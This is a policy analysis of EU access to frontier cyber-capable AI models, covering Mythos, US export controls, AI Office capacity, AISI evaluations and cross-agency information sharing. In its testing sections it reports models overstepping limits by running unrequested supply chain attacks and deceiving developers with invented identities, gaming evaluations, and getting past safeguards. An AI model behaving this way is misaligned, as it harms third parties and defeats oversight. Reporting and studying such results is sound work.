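No EU law obliges a provider to let anyone use its model for defence, even a European cybersecurity agency, bank or hospital that wants to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on the EU market. A court ruling on the research exemption would settle when the Commission may demand access to judge a model's risks, but it would not help organisations that want to use the model for defence.

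Evaluators and defenders also need different kinds of access. An evaluator may want the model's weights or a version without safeguards, but only while the tests last. A defender can often use an ordinary account, but needs it every day, including during a crisis, and may have to send the provider its own code. In 2026 Europeans had the most trouble getting access for defence, and the model they most wanted was Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

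### Mythos in Europe

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, the model raised concern because in tests it found thousands of unknown software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and could combine flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic reported that the model's success rate at exploiting flaws by itself was 72.4%, compared with almost zero for the earlier Opus 4.6.

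Anthropic therefore chose structured access, releasing a model, or its riskier capabilities, only to vetted users. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, which could use Mythos only for defence. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), the British AI Security Institute was the only participating organisation outside the United States. Anthropic later announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

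Europeans without access still benefited indirectly. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in its software, a hospital in Lyon that uses the software gets the fix too. Techzine reports that Anthropic also let its partners share their findings with outsiders, including regulators. But an American company has little reason to check the software that a small European supplier wrote for that hospital.

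Germany's BSI had no such early access. In June it told dpa-AFX only that it was in contact with Anthropic, and there seems to be no public confirmation that it obtained the model later.

The European Commission negotiated with Anthropic on behalf of ENISA. After several weeks of talks and a meeting in San Francisco in late May, Anthropic made a formal offer, which the Commission confirmed on 1 June. Some news outlets then ran premature headlines saying that ENISA had gained access. The Decoder repeatedly asked the agency for comment over several days in June but received none.

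The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. The details of those talks are not public, but an agency might hesitate over Anthropic's standard conditions. As Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains, customers of Mythos models must by default let the company retain data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. An agency that used the model to scan a power company's software could leave a list of unrepaired flaws on an American company's servers for a month. Anthropic plans to let customers keep the data on their own infrastructure instead, but this option was not yet available in late November.

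ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing the model, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). His confirmation came five months after Mythos first appeared and three months after selected partners had received Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

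Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, and the Commission said that ENISA would not have access to the new version. By 25 November the current version was Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's own test of how well its models rediscover known flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. If ENISA still has only Mythos 5, it is two versions behind the best-equipped defenders.

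It is less clear what ENISA has learned, since it does not appear to have published any results from its Mythos tests by early December. According to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), the agency's 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity kept the threat level at "substantial", but that rating did not yet account for AI because ENISA was still evaluating its effect.

There is also no public sign that the AI Office has obtained Mythos. It may have a legal route that ENISA lacks. Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and has been on sale worldwide since July. The AI Office could argue that evaluating Fable 5 means examining the underlying model, including what it can do without those safeguards. The AI Office might then see more of the model than ENISA does. But its power is to evaluate the model,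 so it could not simply pass that access on to a hospital that wanted to scan its own network.

### The American order

In June the US government cut off European access to one of these models and put access to the other in doubt. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

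The government was worried because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company later said that every other model it tested could reproduce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the episode shows how a security decision can differ from a regulator's. Washington removed a model from sale within hours, without the hearing or reasoned decision that the Commission would have to give a provider before fining it.

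The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, both American and foreign.

European users therefore lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of an American decision. The decision also delayed access for ENISA, which did not have it yet. Business Standard reports that the restrictions complicated talks that were already slow because of disagreement over the type and scope of access. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, the only version that existed when Anthropic made its offer, so it cannot be the only reason ENISA had to wait, and nobody outside the talks can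 say how much of the delay it caused.

The US government could also reimpose the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to do so if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included working with the government on protocols for future models and reporting malicious activity to it. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over access a "kill switch".

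### The Blueprint for structured access

In its July Action Plan, the European Commission promised to work with ENISA on a European Blueprint for structured access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities. The Blueprint would be guidance on how providers can give European organisations access. It would create no new obligations, so providers could still refuse.

The Commission wants criteria for each type of organisation that might qualify: EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. The document should also describe how to identify suitable organisations in each group. Security criteria would ensure that access does not itself create undue risk, for example through a badly protected Mythos account at a water company, which would be valuable to a criminal.

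Another sensible criterion for access might be an organisation's ability to fix flaws. Help Net Security reports that 45% of the IT service management providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Attackers sometimes need only hours to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack. A company that takes three months to install available patches would gain little from a model that finds more flaws, and the list of new flaws could leak. But a rule that favoured well-run organisations would exclude many of those most at risk, unless someone helped them fix the flaws.

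A common mechanism would arrange access for eligible organisations so that they need not each negotiate alone. It should also encourage providers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and let European organisations with access to the same model share what they learn. Early notice could have helped in April 2026, when Anthropic had chosen its first partners before the Commission began asking for access.

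The Blueprint should also include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws access. The Commission has not said what these would be. Defenders could switch to another provider, but the leading alternatives are also American, and the US government could restrict them too. Defenders could also keep an open-source model ready on European servers, where nobody abroad could switch it off. The Action Plan already encourages operators to use such models, which may be good enough for routine work but would be less useful against flaws that only the best models can find.

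For wider use, the Commission will explore joint procurement, in which the EU and member states buy access together. A joint contract could get better terms than 27 small ones, and a provider would lose more by breaking it, but it could not oblige an American company to ignore an order from the US government.

The Commission's target for the Blueprint was the last quarter of 2026. No published version seems to have appeared by early December, though the deadline had not yet passed. The Blueprint is separate from the one Commission President Ursula von der Leyen received on 30 November, which contains ten proposals for using more AI in European industry, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026).

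If the final document follows the plan, it will probably help most when a provider is willing in principle to grant access but the two sides cannot agree on who qualifies and under what conditions, which was ENISA's situation for much of the summer.

### Dependence on American companies

The companies whose models Europe wants work closely with a foreign government's security agencies. According to Techzine, the Pentagon uses Mythos to find and fix flaws in US government systems. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic sends engineers to help the government deploy the company's models, including for offensive operations. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and a large amount of computing power, and to have its own technical staff work with them. It also agreed to share its threat reports with the government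 before publishing them.

The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reports that Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over military and surveillance uses of its technology, and that the administration had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Even a company that quarrels openly with Washington had to cut off its foreign customers the same day the order came, so Europeans cannot rely on a provider's goodwill to protect them.

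The AI Office had asked outside experts about this problem before the June order. Its Expert Forum on Frontier AI first met in April. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the resulting report, which came out on 15 July and draws on more than 100 experts. The experts found that companies outside the EU do most frontier development and that weaker models are an imperfect substitute. They advised the EU to strengthen its ability to access, choose and control frontier models, and warned that the next one or two years could be decisive.

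The experts said computing infrastructure and the energy to power it were the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted easier access to capital for growing companies and clearer law on training data. The forum includes European AI developers and investors, who would benefit from many of these measures, and its report does not represent the Commission's official position. But the Commission warns about dependence at least as strongly in the Action Plan, saying that Europe could remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others can suddenly switch off. It estimates that sovereign frontier capabilities would need hundreds of billions of euros of investment.

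Money on that scale will not produce a European equivalent of Mythos in time for the next dispute. In the nearer term, the experts suggested that the EU work out what leverage it already has and develop a strategy for using it. The sources of leverage they listed were its market size, its industrial base, its lead in some parts of the AI supply chain and its "regulatory strength".

Regulation is an awkward item on that list. If it means that companies adapt to European rules because they want European customers, the AI Act already provides leverage. But if the Commission offered to enforce the rules less strictly in return for access to a provider's model, it would give up the independence that makes its supervision worth having. The published summary does not specify which of these the experts meant.

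### Does dependence weaken enforcement?

The Commission has a potential conflict of interest because it supervises Anthropic under the AI Act and also negotiated with the company for ENISA's access. An official who has spent months asking a company for access may be less willing to recommend fining it. In late August, the Commission sent Anthropic questions about its safety practices. About two weeks later, it publicly credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the Mythos deal.

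Dependence also makes the Commission's heaviest sanction, ordering a model off the EU market, less credible, because it would take the model from European defenders. Only vetted organisations are authorised to use Mythos, so withdrawing it would almost entirely affect people trying to protect or improve something. A fine or an order to strengthen safeguards would avoid this problem, unless the company responded by leaving the market.

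The US government could retaliate even if the company does not. The US president has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and his administration has shown that it can cut off access to a model in an afternoon. The Commission has to consider both when it decides whether to open a formal case.

The Commission's actions in 2026 give only limited support to the idea that dependence held it back. It questioned Anthropic while ENISA's access was still undecided, and Anthropic granted the access anyway. In early November, when ENISA depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for its tests, the Commission sent both companies more detailed questions about the break-ins, and by December it was reportedly planning formal proceedings. If the Commission had exchanged leniency for access, it would be unlikely to have become more demanding after ENISA got that access.

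By early December, four months after it gained the power to do more, the Commission had still only asked questions. This might reflect fear of losing access or of angering Washington. It might equally reflect a new office taking care over its first case, with real legal doubt about whether the Act covers testing. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI made access conditional on lenient enforcement, but such a condition could be tacit and hard for outsiders to detect. If the Commission dropped a case without explanation soon after a new access deal, that would be better evidence than anything available so far.

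The companies have their own reasons not to punish the EU. They want to sell to European businesses, and if Anthropic cut ENISA off after a fine, the agency could turn to OpenAI. Anthropic has also said, while criticising Washington, that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. The AI Act's procedure fits that description better than the June directive did. Anthropic would therefore find it awkward to treat a well-reasoned European decision as a hostile act, although it would no doubt contest one that ordered a recall.

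Dependence on a particular company therefore seems manageable as long as several compete, but dependence on the United States is harder to manage because its government can restrict all of them at once. The Commission could reduce its internal conflict by leaving negotiations over access to ENISA and keeping the officials who investigate providers out of them. Public criteria in the Blueprint would also help, because if everyone could see that ENISA qualified for a model, a provider that withdrew access just after a fine would have to give another reason.

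## Who is able to test for these risks?

Access to a model is of little use to a public body that cannot test it. The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate frontier models, but the most detailed public tests of 2026 came from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of a non-EU government and has no power over the companies.

### How an evaluation works

Signatories of the Code of Practice assess each systemic risk in a series of steps, summarised on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An outside tester would follow much the same steps.

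The tester starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse the model, what help they would want from it and what harm could follow. A cyber scenario might involve a moderately skilled criminal group that wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. A biological one might involve someone with a biology degree who wants to produce a dangerous pathogen. The scenario determines what is worth testing. If the criminals can already write the malware but cannot get into the hospital's network, testing whether the model can write malware would miss the danger.

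Next, the tester measures what the model can do, usually with its safeguards off, because an attacker might get round them or steal the model. In the cyber case, the model can attack a simulated network, known as a cyber range, while the tester records how far it gets. In the biological case, testers cannot let the model help make a real weapon, so they use proxies, such as lab tasks that need similar skills but involve harmless material. They can also give one group of non-experts the model and compare its results with those of a group without it. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in December 2025, summarised AISI's findings that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at lab work that they could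 not have done before. The second finding matters more for the scenario, because someone can know how a procedure works and still fail at it in a lab.

The tester then switches the safeguards back on and tries to defeat them. According to the same government summary, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation. They still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested. For models that anyone can download, the test also has to cover changes to the model itself. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data worked as a safeguard for downloadable models that design proteins, but that further training might undo it.

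Finally, someone has to judge how much harm the model would do in the real world. Suppose the tests suggest that it would raise a criminal group's chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3%. That means one extra successful attack every five years if ten groups try each year, but 20 extra a year if a thousand do. Testers can't learn from the model how many groups will try. The provider then compares its estimate with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin partly because its testers may have failed to get the model's best performance.

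The steps differ in how much they depend on security agencies:

| Step | Need for security specialists | Need for classified knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | High, to tell realistic attacks from unrealistic ones | High, because intelligence services know what criminals and hostile states are attempting |
| Capability test | High: experienced hackers for cyber, biosecurity experts for biology | Low for most cyber tests; higher for biology, where a detailed test could itself guide an attacker |
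| Safeguard test | High, both to get round the safeguards and to recognise a dangerous answer | Usually low, unless a service has learned of a secret method |
| Judgement of real-world harm | High, to estimate how well real defences would hold | High, because it depends on the number of attackers and on unrepaired flaws in important networks |

A regulator with good hackers but no access to secrets could therefore carry out the two middle steps fairly well for cyber risks, but it would have to rely on public information or guesswork for the first and last steps.

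### The British tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

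In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's earlier *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

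Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the May results do not prove that the newer Mythos was better than GPT-5.5. They do show that both models could sometimes take over a weakly defended network without human help.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review its security design. Unlike in the earlier range, AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. The models started without login details and had to gain control of the research division's computers.

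AISI published the results on 1 December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

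These tests measured what models can do when told to attack. In September AISI also examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its task. It ran the model in a simulation with its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, switched off. The model completed a supply chain attack, which tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the model invented identities to deceive software developers. It still completed some of these attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. The result is therefore relevant to loss of control as well as cyber offence.

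### From a simulated network to a real one

These percentages don't measure the probability that a real attack will succeed. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the September and December tests, but a criminal with an ordinary account would first have to get past them. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for triggering alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion.

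The models may be weakest at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, barely above the 51% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, yet the same model took over AISI's hardened network in every run it completed. The two results are compatible because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI had switched off one of Windows' main password protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in its router settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. A regulator that relied on only one of these tests could seriously misjudge the model's abilities.

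Testing is also difficult because models sometimes notice they are in a simulation. AISI calls this the main limitation of its September test, since GPT-6 Astra might have behaved differently on the real internet. AISI found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so testers have to read the record of each run to see how the model got its score.

In other ways, the tests may understate what the models can do, because a human could steer the model or give it better tools and a larger budget. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

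Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a simpler argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predicting real attacks directly from benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence that the capability is harmless, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and criminals may need time to learn how to use a new tool.

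Testing can also put outsiders at risk, as AISI's incident in July 2026 showed. In that exercise of 122 runs with seven models, AISI gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. It kept the agents offline for Zero Energy, which was safer but less realistic. Any European body that wants to test frontier models will face the same choice between realism and safety, and will need a secure facility as well as skilled testers.

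### The AI Office's staff and money

Running these tests costs little compared with preparing them. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000, while the range took five months to build. The AI Office can already demand a model's weights, so what it lacks most is probably people who can design a good test and understand the results.

Reports differ slightly on how many people work in the AI Office unit that evaluates frontier models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays a *Politico* report, gives 37 and identifies the unit as A3, one of six in the office. On its website, the European Commission calls one of the six units "AI Safety" and says the whole office has more than 125 staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140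 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, a figure that may include a few people outside the unit.

All these sources put the number at around 40, compared with more than 250 people at the British institute. The gap in testing capacity is probably wider, because the AI Office also needs lawyers and policy officials to write guidance, deal with providers and prepare cases. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but not how many of them could test a model.

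The unit had no permanent head until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025, when the office still lacked a lead scientific adviser (Bertuzzi, 2025). tportal notes that Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in the Commission, but had not worked directly on AI safety. His lack of direct experience may not matter much if he can hire people who have worked in the field.

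Hiring specialists is difficult under the EU's pay and recruitment rules, which Grimm has criticised. The Commission must also normally employ EU citizens, which rules out most of the British and American specialists AISI can recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two people had left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. It also cites figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, which put AISI's initial funding at £100 million and the AI Office's at €46.5 million.

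People who want stricter enforcement have proposed many more staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Extra posts would help only if the Commission could fill them with people who know how to attack a network or assess a biological experiment.

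The Commission can also buy expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, including work on weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. This is a sensible way around the hiring rules, which don't bind contractors. But the AI Office still needs its own experts to decide what to order and to notice when a contractor has tested the wrong thing. It can ask its scientific panel, whose remit includes evaluation methods, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) notes. However, the panel's advice can't replace staff who work with the models every day.

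Without such staff, the office must rely heavily on providers' definitions of safety. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that testing involves decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive result and when to stop, as well as measurements. Providers do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. The office could then compare companies more easily, but it would still need experts to recognise bad decisions. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies' laboratories, which would show officials how these decisions are made but would require more of the staff the office lacks.

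### Independent evaluators

The Code of Practice partly makes up for the AI Office's small size by requiring outside tests. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent external evaluators must evaluate a provider's model, in addition to the provider's own staff. The provider must send any available reports from these evaluators to the AI Office with its Model Report. The Code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a provider that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator.

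The second exception could matter a great deal, because there are few such evaluators. The European Commission says that most of the leading ones are based outside the EU. A provider could honestly report that no suitable evaluator was available, particularly for biological risks, and release the model relying on its own tests. It would have to account for the extra uncertainty, but it would decide for itself how much that uncertainty mattered.

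The Code also provides for testing after release. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless a model that is at least as safe is available instead. They may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and they must normally allow publication within 30 business days. These obligations are an advantage over testing by an institute whose access depends on a company's goodwill.

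An evaluator chosen by a provider still has a reason to please that provider. Evaluators can also make mistakes, as Irregular did when its misconfigured test environment let Anthropic's models reach real companies. The Commission plans to propose criteria for who qualifies as an evaluator under the Code. If the criteria cover expertise and independence but not secure test environments, the EU could require providers to commission tests that cause break-ins.

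### Two European projects

The Commission wants some of this expertise inside the EU, and its Action Plan contains two separate projects. The first project is an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, planned for 2027, which the Commission will create through a public call. It must cover cybersecurity and may also cover fields such as biotechnology. It would measure models' capabilities and the strength of their safeguards, give early warning of risks and support the AI Office's supervision. The second project is the ENISA and Joint Research Centre platform for testing AI in cyber defence, planned for the last quarter of 2026.

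The evaluation capacity is meant to help providers comply with the Code and to give the AI Office a European option for third-party evaluations. If it tested a model for a provider and the AI Office then asked it to check the provider's work, it would be checking its own results. The Commission could avoid this by using a different evaluator for the second test, if one existed.

Timing is also a problem for the EU's evaluation capacity. In 2026 tests, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could be free to download between January and April 2027. The evaluation capacity may not have hired its first tester by then. The testing platform should come sooner, but the Commission does not intend it for checking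 compliance with the AI Act.

The Commission keeps the projects apart on the grounds that they answer different questions with different skills, which is partly right. A power company wants to know whether a model finds the flaws in its software without raising too many false alarms, and it will use a normal version with the safeguards on. An evaluator looking for systemic risk wants to know the worst the model could do without its safeguards. Participants on the platform will also use their own model access and tools, so their results will not be comparable enough to support a legal decision. Operators may also be more willing to join a platform if it does not belong to a regulator.

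The argument about skills is less convincing. Both projects need people who can build a realistic network, run a model in it safely and use the records to work out what it did. The British institute combines these skills, and consulted the NCSC on the design of its harder ranges. Europe has too few such people to divide them between two projects without good reason. The Commission already wants the platform to reuse existing cyber ranges rather than build new ones, and could let the evaluation capacity use the same ranges with different rules and separate results.

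The greater risk is that findings stay with whoever made them. Suppose a power company is testing a model's defensive skills on the platform and discovers that the model can shut down a simulated control system. That is evidence of systemic risk, though the company was not looking for it. Under the Action Plan, ENISA will aggregate the results, and industry partners that contribute a range may receive some of the aggregated information, but the plan does not provide for telling the AI Office about a particular dangerous result. The evaluation capacity is meant to produce early warnings, but the plan does not specify who should receive them. The AI Office could therefore ask a provider for evidence of a danger without knowing that a European power company had already found it.

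## Can regulators and security agencies tell each other what they know?

The AI Office's files on frontier models could help a cybersecurity agency decide which networks to protect first. An intelligence service's knowledge of who is trying to misuse a model could help the AI Office decide what to test. EU law allows the AI Office to share its information in some cases, but gives it no right to ask for intelligence.

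### From the AI Office to a security agency

A Model Report contains much that defenders would want to see. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must describe the limits of its safeguards and include five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also outline its development plans for the next six months and how it expects future models to differ. If an agency learned in March that models would probably be able to attack industrial control systems by September, it could warn power companies in time.

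Article 78 of the AI Act governs what the AI Office may do with such files. It also binds the Commission, national supervisors and everyone else who helps apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, source code, inspections, legal proceedings, classified information, and public and national security interests. *Recital 167* gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities, so the legislators saw confidentiality partly as a way to make sharing safe.

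Article 78 also preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. So the AI Office could probably tell Germany's BSI that a model had found a way into software that many hospitals use, especially if the Office left out how the model works. But the article does not name any security agency as a recipient or give one a right to request information.

Under Article 75 as adopted in 2024, a national market surveillance authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model has a right to request that information from the AI Office. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, which is too slow for an attack in progress. Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities under a confidentiality agreement, but the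 British AI Security Institute might not qualify because it is not a regulator.

Giving a whole Model Report to an intelligence service would be harder to justify. Authorities may request only what they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. A service that wanted the report to improve its hacking tools would have a very different purpose, and the company could reasonably object.

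Companies cannot block all sharing by calling everything a trade secret. Margoni and King (2026) describe trade secrecy under the Act as a conditional, reviewable right, and note that recent laws and court rulings increasingly subject such claims to independent scrutiny. An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is more critical, arguing that Article 78 is imbalanced in practice and proposing confidential but enforceable access for regulators. That would help the AI Office get information from companies, but a cybersecurity agency would still depend on the Office's willingness to pass it on.

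Officials have an incentive to be cautious about sharing information, because the company may complain if they share too much, while sharing too little may never be noticed. In its Action Plan, the European Commission asks ENISA to explore ways to help AI providers share threat intelligence. It also wants national cybersecurity authorities to assess the preparedness of critical infrastructure together, working with the AI Board "as appropriate". These plans could build useful habits of cooperation, but they give no agency access to the AI Office's files.

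### From an intelligence service to the AI Office

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The NIS2 Directive contains a similar exception.

The words "it considers" give governments wide but not unlimited freedom. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled against Austria, which had ordered passports and other official documents from one printing company without inviting bids. Austria argued that a tender could expose sensitive information, but the Court found that Austria had not shown why it could not protect that information within a tender.

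Disputes over Article 346 would rarely arise, because the AI Act does not let the Commission demand intelligence. The Commission can send information requests to providers but not to the BND. An intelligence service will share what it knows only if it sees a benefit, and it has good reasons to hesitate. For example, a detail about a criminal group's plans may reveal who informed on the group or which phone the service is tapping.

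The information may also belong to another country. Intelligence services normally share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without the originator's consent. If an American agency told the BND about a weakness in an American company's model, the BND would need American permission to tell the AI Office. The US government might not want to help the EU build a case against that company.

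If a service agrees to share information, the rules on classified information limit who can read it. The EU has four classification levels. To read information at the lowest level, "restricted", an official needs a reason to know it and a security briefing. From "confidential" upwards, the official also needs a security clearance, which depends on vetting by their own country. Staff must keep the documents in approved rooms and on approved computer systems, and the originator must agree before anyone lowers their classification or passes them on.

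A few cleared officials would not be enough for the AI Office. The engineer who designs a test, the lawyer who drafts a decision and the manager who signs it might all need to see the material, as might any members of the scientific panel whose advice the Office wanted. Vetting can take months, so a security service that wants quick action would do better to send a short note at the lowest classification level. The note could suggest testing a particular model against a particular product, without explaining why.

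### Secret evidence before a judge

A company that the Commission wants to fine has the right to see the file on its case, respond to the accusations and receive reasons for the decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows information to be kept confidential for legitimate reasons, but a court must still be able to check whether the decision is based on facts.

The EU courts have worked out much of this in terrorism cases. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of an EU measure that froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had linked to al-Qaeda. The EU institutions had not produced evidence for the accusations, which he denied. The Court accepted that judges may look at secret material without showing it to the other side if there are good reasons to withhold it. They may require a summary instead, and must consider how far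 the secrecy affects the weight of the evidence.

The General Court, which would normally hear a company's challenge first, has had a special procedure for secret evidence since 2015. It can base a judgment on evidence the company has not seen, but only as far as strictly necessary, and it must take into account that the company could not respond. Secret evidence is therefore usable in principle, but an intelligence service would have to let judges in Luxembourg read it, and the judges might give it little weight in a case about a fine of several hundred million euros.

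Treating intelligence as a lead is usually more practical than using it as evidence. The Commission can request information without suspecting a breach, so it does not have to reveal that a secret service prompted its questions. If an intercept describes a way round a model's safeguards, the AI Office can try the method itself, as a security institute could, and show the provider the results of that test instead of the intercept.

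This works only if the AI Office can reproduce what the service knows. Testers could do little with an intercept in which a criminal merely boasts of having a method, and no test can confirm that a group intends to attack a water utility next week. Even a good test may reveal the source, because a group whose secret method is suddenly blocked may guess that someone is listening.

### A break-in at a hospital

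After an AI incident, several organisations may hold different parts of what the authorities need to know, even though much of it is not secret. Suppose an AI company outside the EU is testing a new frontier model, and a configuration mistake lets an agent onto the internet. The agent exploits an unknown flaw in remote access software to enter the network of a large Belgian hospital. It copies patient records and slows the booking system for a day.

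Three sets of rules could require a report. Each places the duty on a different organisation:

| | Code of Practice | NIS2 Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The AI company, if it has signed the safety chapter | The hospital | The maker of the remote access software |
| To whom | The AI Office and, as applicable, national competent authorities | The national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or the competent authority | A national CSIRT and ENISA, through a shared platform |
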